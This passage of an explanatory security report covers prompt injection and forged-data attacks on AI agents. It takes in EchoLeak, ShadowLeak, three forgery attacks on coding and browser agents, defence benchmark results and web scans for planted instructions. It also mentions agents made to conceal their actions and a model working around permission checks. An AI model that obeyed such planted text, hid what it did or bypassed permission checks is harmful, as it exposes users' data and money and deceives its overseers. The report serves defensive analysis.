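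Microsoft deployed its fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure how much damage the flaw could do and are not evidence that it did any.

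The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email with invisible instructions could make the agent find sensitive messages in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address that contained data from them. The request came from the research service, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in a company's monitoring of its own computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August. This is another demonstration with no known victims, though most victims would have had little chance of noticing.

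### Agent data injection

EchoLeak's email contained instructions, although it disguised whom they were for. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an attacker can attack an agent without giving it instructions, by forging facts that it relies on. The paper defines agent data injection more narrowly than planting any false statement. An email that lies about a deadline would not count, but one that makes the agent believe the lie came from the user's boss would.

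The attack exploits the way software presents data to a model. The model receives an email as labelled fields, with punctuation showing where each one begins and ends. The mail system fills in the sender's address, which the agent can normally trust, and the sender writes the body, which could contain anything. An attacker can imitate this layout in the body so that one email looks to the model like two, the second from a trusted colleague.

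Programmers usually prevent this kind of forgery by altering any punctuation in the outsider's text that could be mistaken for structure. That works for ordinary software, which follows strict rules, but a model infers structure from how the text looks. When Choi and colleagues used the wrong punctuation marks in data sent to GPT-5.2, the forgeries still succeeded 36% to 43% of the time.

They demonstrated three attacks on products in use:

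- **A false button.** A product review describes a "read more" button but gives it the internal number of the page's real "buy now" button. An agent summarising the reviews tries to read more and buys the product. This worked on Anthropic's Chrome extension, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.
- **A false author.** A comment on GitHub appears to contain a fix from one of the project's maintainers. A coding agent told to apply the maintainer's fix runs the attacker's command instead.
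- **A false check.** The description of a proposed code change contains a forged record of the agent inspecting some harmless code. The agent concludes that it has finished its review and accepts the real, malicious code.

The second and third attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The first failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each button a random identifier that an attacker can't predict.

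In separate tests without an agent, the researchers asked six models simple questions about data that contained forgeries, such as who wrote the first comment. In JSON data, 31% to 43% of the forgeries succeeded. On web pages, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The web percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that the web test had only 15 attack cases, so the differences between models are very uncertain.

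### Why injection filters missed it

Choi and colleagues then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested several defences on an agent running GPT-5.2.

| Defence | What it does | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training is the only protection | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Looks for planted instructions in tool results | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether the agent's actions match the user's request | 45.4% |
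| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, without policies | Keeps untrusted text away from the planning model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on each value | 0.0% |

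PromptGuard 2 flagged 35% of the ordinary injections in the benchmark but none of the 108 forgeries. It looks for commands aimed at a model, and a forged sender's name isn't a command. AlignmentCheck passed 94 of the 108 forgeries and referred the other 14 to a person, but identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14. It misses these attacks because when a user asks an agent to apply the maintainer's fix and the agent applies a fix that carries the maintainer's name, the action matches the request.

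Planning in advance also gave limited protection, because the forgery changes a value inside a step that the user wanted. Strict CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. The normal version might have done better than 23.1% without a bug the researchers found, which let some untrusted values lose their labels. With random tags, the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks, but an attacker could succeed by adding a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a history that the agent had to total.

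The paper contrasts the 49.1% rate with a 0.2% rate for ordinary instruction injection on the same undefended agent. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the instructions were AgentDojo's existing attacks, which developers have been able to train against since 2024, while the researchers wrote the forgeries themselves. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, newly written instructions worked far better than the benchmark's stock message. The forgeries clearly expose a real weakness, but a fair test would compare them with equally new instructions.

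An attacker also needs to know how the agent lays out its data. Anyone can inspect the layout in software that runs on the user's machine. When the layout existed only on a company's servers, the researchers had to get the model to reveal it, which took varying effort. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all confirmed that the attack was valid. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. No attackers had been publicly reported using the method at that time, so it counts, like EchoLeak, as a demonstrated flaw.

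### What confirmation requests showed the user

Most of the products in these demonstrations showed the user a confirmation message before doing anything risky. Anthropic's Chrome extension showed one before clicking, but it contained only a request to click an element, without naming the element or giving a reason. A user who wanted a summary of the reviews would have had no way to know that the click would buy something.

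The coding agents gave users more information, but it was misleading. They asked for approval before running a command or accepting a code change, and explained why. The explanation came from the same model that had accepted the forged comment as real, so the user read that a maintainer had recommended the command. A more detailed explanation could make this worse by making the false account more convincing. The software could help by fetching the comment's real author directly from GitHub and displaying the name beside the command, so that the user had a fact the model hadn't interpreted.

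Choi and colleagues show what the confirmation messages contained and argue that users would probably approve them, but they did not test how real users respond. Some developers would open the original page and notice the deception, while others approve routine commands without reading them. The researchers point out that a developer who rechecks every proposed change by hand gains little from an agent that reviews code.

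In other cases, users never got a useful chance to confirm the action. In EchoLeak, the data leaked when the browser displayed Copilot's answer, a step users don't expect to approve. Cline's bug-sorting agent ran automatically.

Confirmation also fails if the software can't tell a real click from a forged one. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found this problem in Anthropic's Chrome extension in July 2026. Another browser extension could forge the click that starts one of nine built-in tasks and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attacker chooses from existing tasks and doesn't plant any text, so this isn't prompt injection. The user must already have installed the hostile extension. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical when the user had switched on "Act without asking", a mode in which the agent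 reads the data silently. The difference in ratings suggests that confirmation offers some protection, at least to a user who wonders why the request has appeared.

### Planted text on the open web

In the spring of 2026, three security teams published the results of their searches for planted text. All three found people trying to influence AI agents through web pages.

| Search | Where it looked | What it found |
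|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, March | Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring data | 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing injections, including a page aimed at AI systems that check advertisements |
| Google, April | A public archive with 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly edition | Mostly pranks, advice to AI readers, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away, with a few attempts at theft or destruction |
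| Forcepoint, April | Live websites flagged by the company's monitoring | Ten pages, some of which asked agents to send money, delete files or reveal secret keys |

Google carried out the largest search. It began by looking for familiar phrases, such as those that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, because security researchers quote the same phrases in articles and teaching material. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the surrounding page, and people checked the results. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* shows why this second stage was necessary. The article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it describes, and a simple search for text addressed to AI agents would probably flag it.

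Many of the prompt injections Google found were mild. One was an instruction for agents to change their tone, and others were requests to recommend a business or leave the site alone. A more hostile one sent agents to a page that never finishes loading, to waste their resources. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google thought a command to delete the user's files was unlikely to work.

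The number of cases in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. It also covers only three months, and some of the new pages may come from people who had read about prompt injection and wanted to try it.

Forcepoint's results show how hard it is to judge an author's purpose. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* treats all ten as attacks. One page tells the model to send an API key but also not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle. Another asks for a poem about corn. A third appears to come from a blog owner who wants AI summaries to credit him. Sewani also infers from similar wording on several sites that someone is using organised tools, which is possible,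 but website owners also copy text from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Unit 42 reported the case with the clearest criminal purpose. In December 2025, the team found a page that sold "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the page as an advertisement. The page's author hid the text in several ways, including invisible lettering and encoded passages, so that if a security tool caught one attempt, another might still reach the model. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad-checking system.

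Unit 42 rates the severity of each page by what its author wanted to happen. A hidden comment telling an agent to delete its database is therefore "critical", even if no agent would obey it. This is a sensible way to rank possible harm, but readers can easily mistake a list of critical cases for a list of serious incidents. They also can't add the teams' findings together, because the same website, which asks agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, appears in both Unit 42's report and Forcepoint's.

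### From planted text to a successful attack

A planted instruction harms someone only if an agent visits the page, its software passes the hidden text to the model, the model obeys, and the agent has a tool that can carry out the instruction. For example, the page requesting $5,000 can't succeed against an assistant that has no access to a payment account.

The searches measured only the planted text, and neither Google nor Forcepoint named a system that had followed the instructions on one of the pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) nevertheless says the two companies reported attacks "now being executed against production AI systems in the wild".

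Laboratory tests can show whether hidden instructions work on a particular system. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint experiment on an email summariser with no guardrails. The researchers decided in advance what would count as success, then compared ordinary emails with emails that contained hidden instructions. The hidden instructions took over the summaries. But commercial products usually have some protection, so this result can't be combined with the web scans to estimate how many people have been harmed.

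The searches probably also missed the more skilful attacks. Google and Forcepoint both looked for well-known phrases, and Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon ones. EchoLeak's email was written to avoid sounding like a message to an AI, and a forged author's name contains no command. Google's conclusion that the attacks were unsophisticated is therefore partly a result of how it searched. Its archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, and the attacks on Copilot and Deep Research arrived by private email, which a scan of the web does not cover.

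### Tools for criminals

Some people already use software to plant text. Google found one elaborate passage that seemed to come from a tool for improving a site's search ranking. The passage was promotional, but similar software could insert a fraudulent instruction just as easily.

On 13 August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. The existence of a tool doesn't show how often anyone uses it or whether it works on current products. A tool would still matter, because it lets people with little skill repeat an attack that once took a specialist weeks to find.

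Attackers can also take their methods from published research. When Google searched the web, it saw little use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them on a large scale. The person who attacked Cline used a researcher's method, apparently before it was published. Choi and colleagues have released their test attacks so that developers can check their own products. Anyone else can use the attacks too, and the researchers knew of no fix when they released them.

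### Unreported attacks and missing denominators

The public record is a poor sample of what happens to agents. Researchers tend to test well-known products and publish the attacks that work. Companies often announce a flaw only after fixing it, so demonstrations of fixed flaws are easier to find than reports of attacks in progress. Cline's case is unusually well documented, partly because the project develops its software in public and outsiders could trace what had happened. A similar attack inside a private company might never become known.

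Counting entries in official vulnerability lists would give a misleading idea of where harm has occurred. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 59 campaigns between June 2024 and June 2026 in which attackers spread malicious software through developers' tools. At least 14 used AI agent tooling, for example by hiding instructions in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of a project. None of the 59 had an entry in the vulnerability catalogue while the attackers were active, whereas EchoLeak has an entry but no known victims. Phoenix sells security products and acknowledges that it had limited visibility before 2025, which makes its figures a weak guide to how fast the problem has grown.

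Victims may also fail to notice an attack. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, and participants in the Arena routinely made agents hide their actions. A company that finds its data for sale may never connect the leak with a question an employee asked Copilot months earlier. When Microsoft reports no evidence of exploitation, that is some reassurance because it controls the servers and can search their logs, but the same report is less reassuring from a company that kept no record of what its agent read.

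Even accurate reports rarely include the numbers needed to calculate a rate. Google states roughly how many pages it searched but not how many were malicious. Forcepoint describes ten pages but doesn't say how many it examined. For Cline, reports give the number of downloads but not how many people kept the altered version or suffered any loss.

The most useful rate would be the share of agent sessions in which planted text reached the model and changed what the agent did. To take invented figures, if one session in a million encountered such text and the agent obeyed it 1% of the time, a service with 100 million sessions a day would have about one successful attack a day. Benchmarks give some idea of how often agents obey planted text, but only the companies that run the agents can measure how often their products encounter it. Publishing such a figure is feasible, since Anthropic has already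 reported how often Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks when its own staff used it. The company could do the same for injections by counting the tool results its probes flag and checking a sample of the others by hand for attacks the probes missed.
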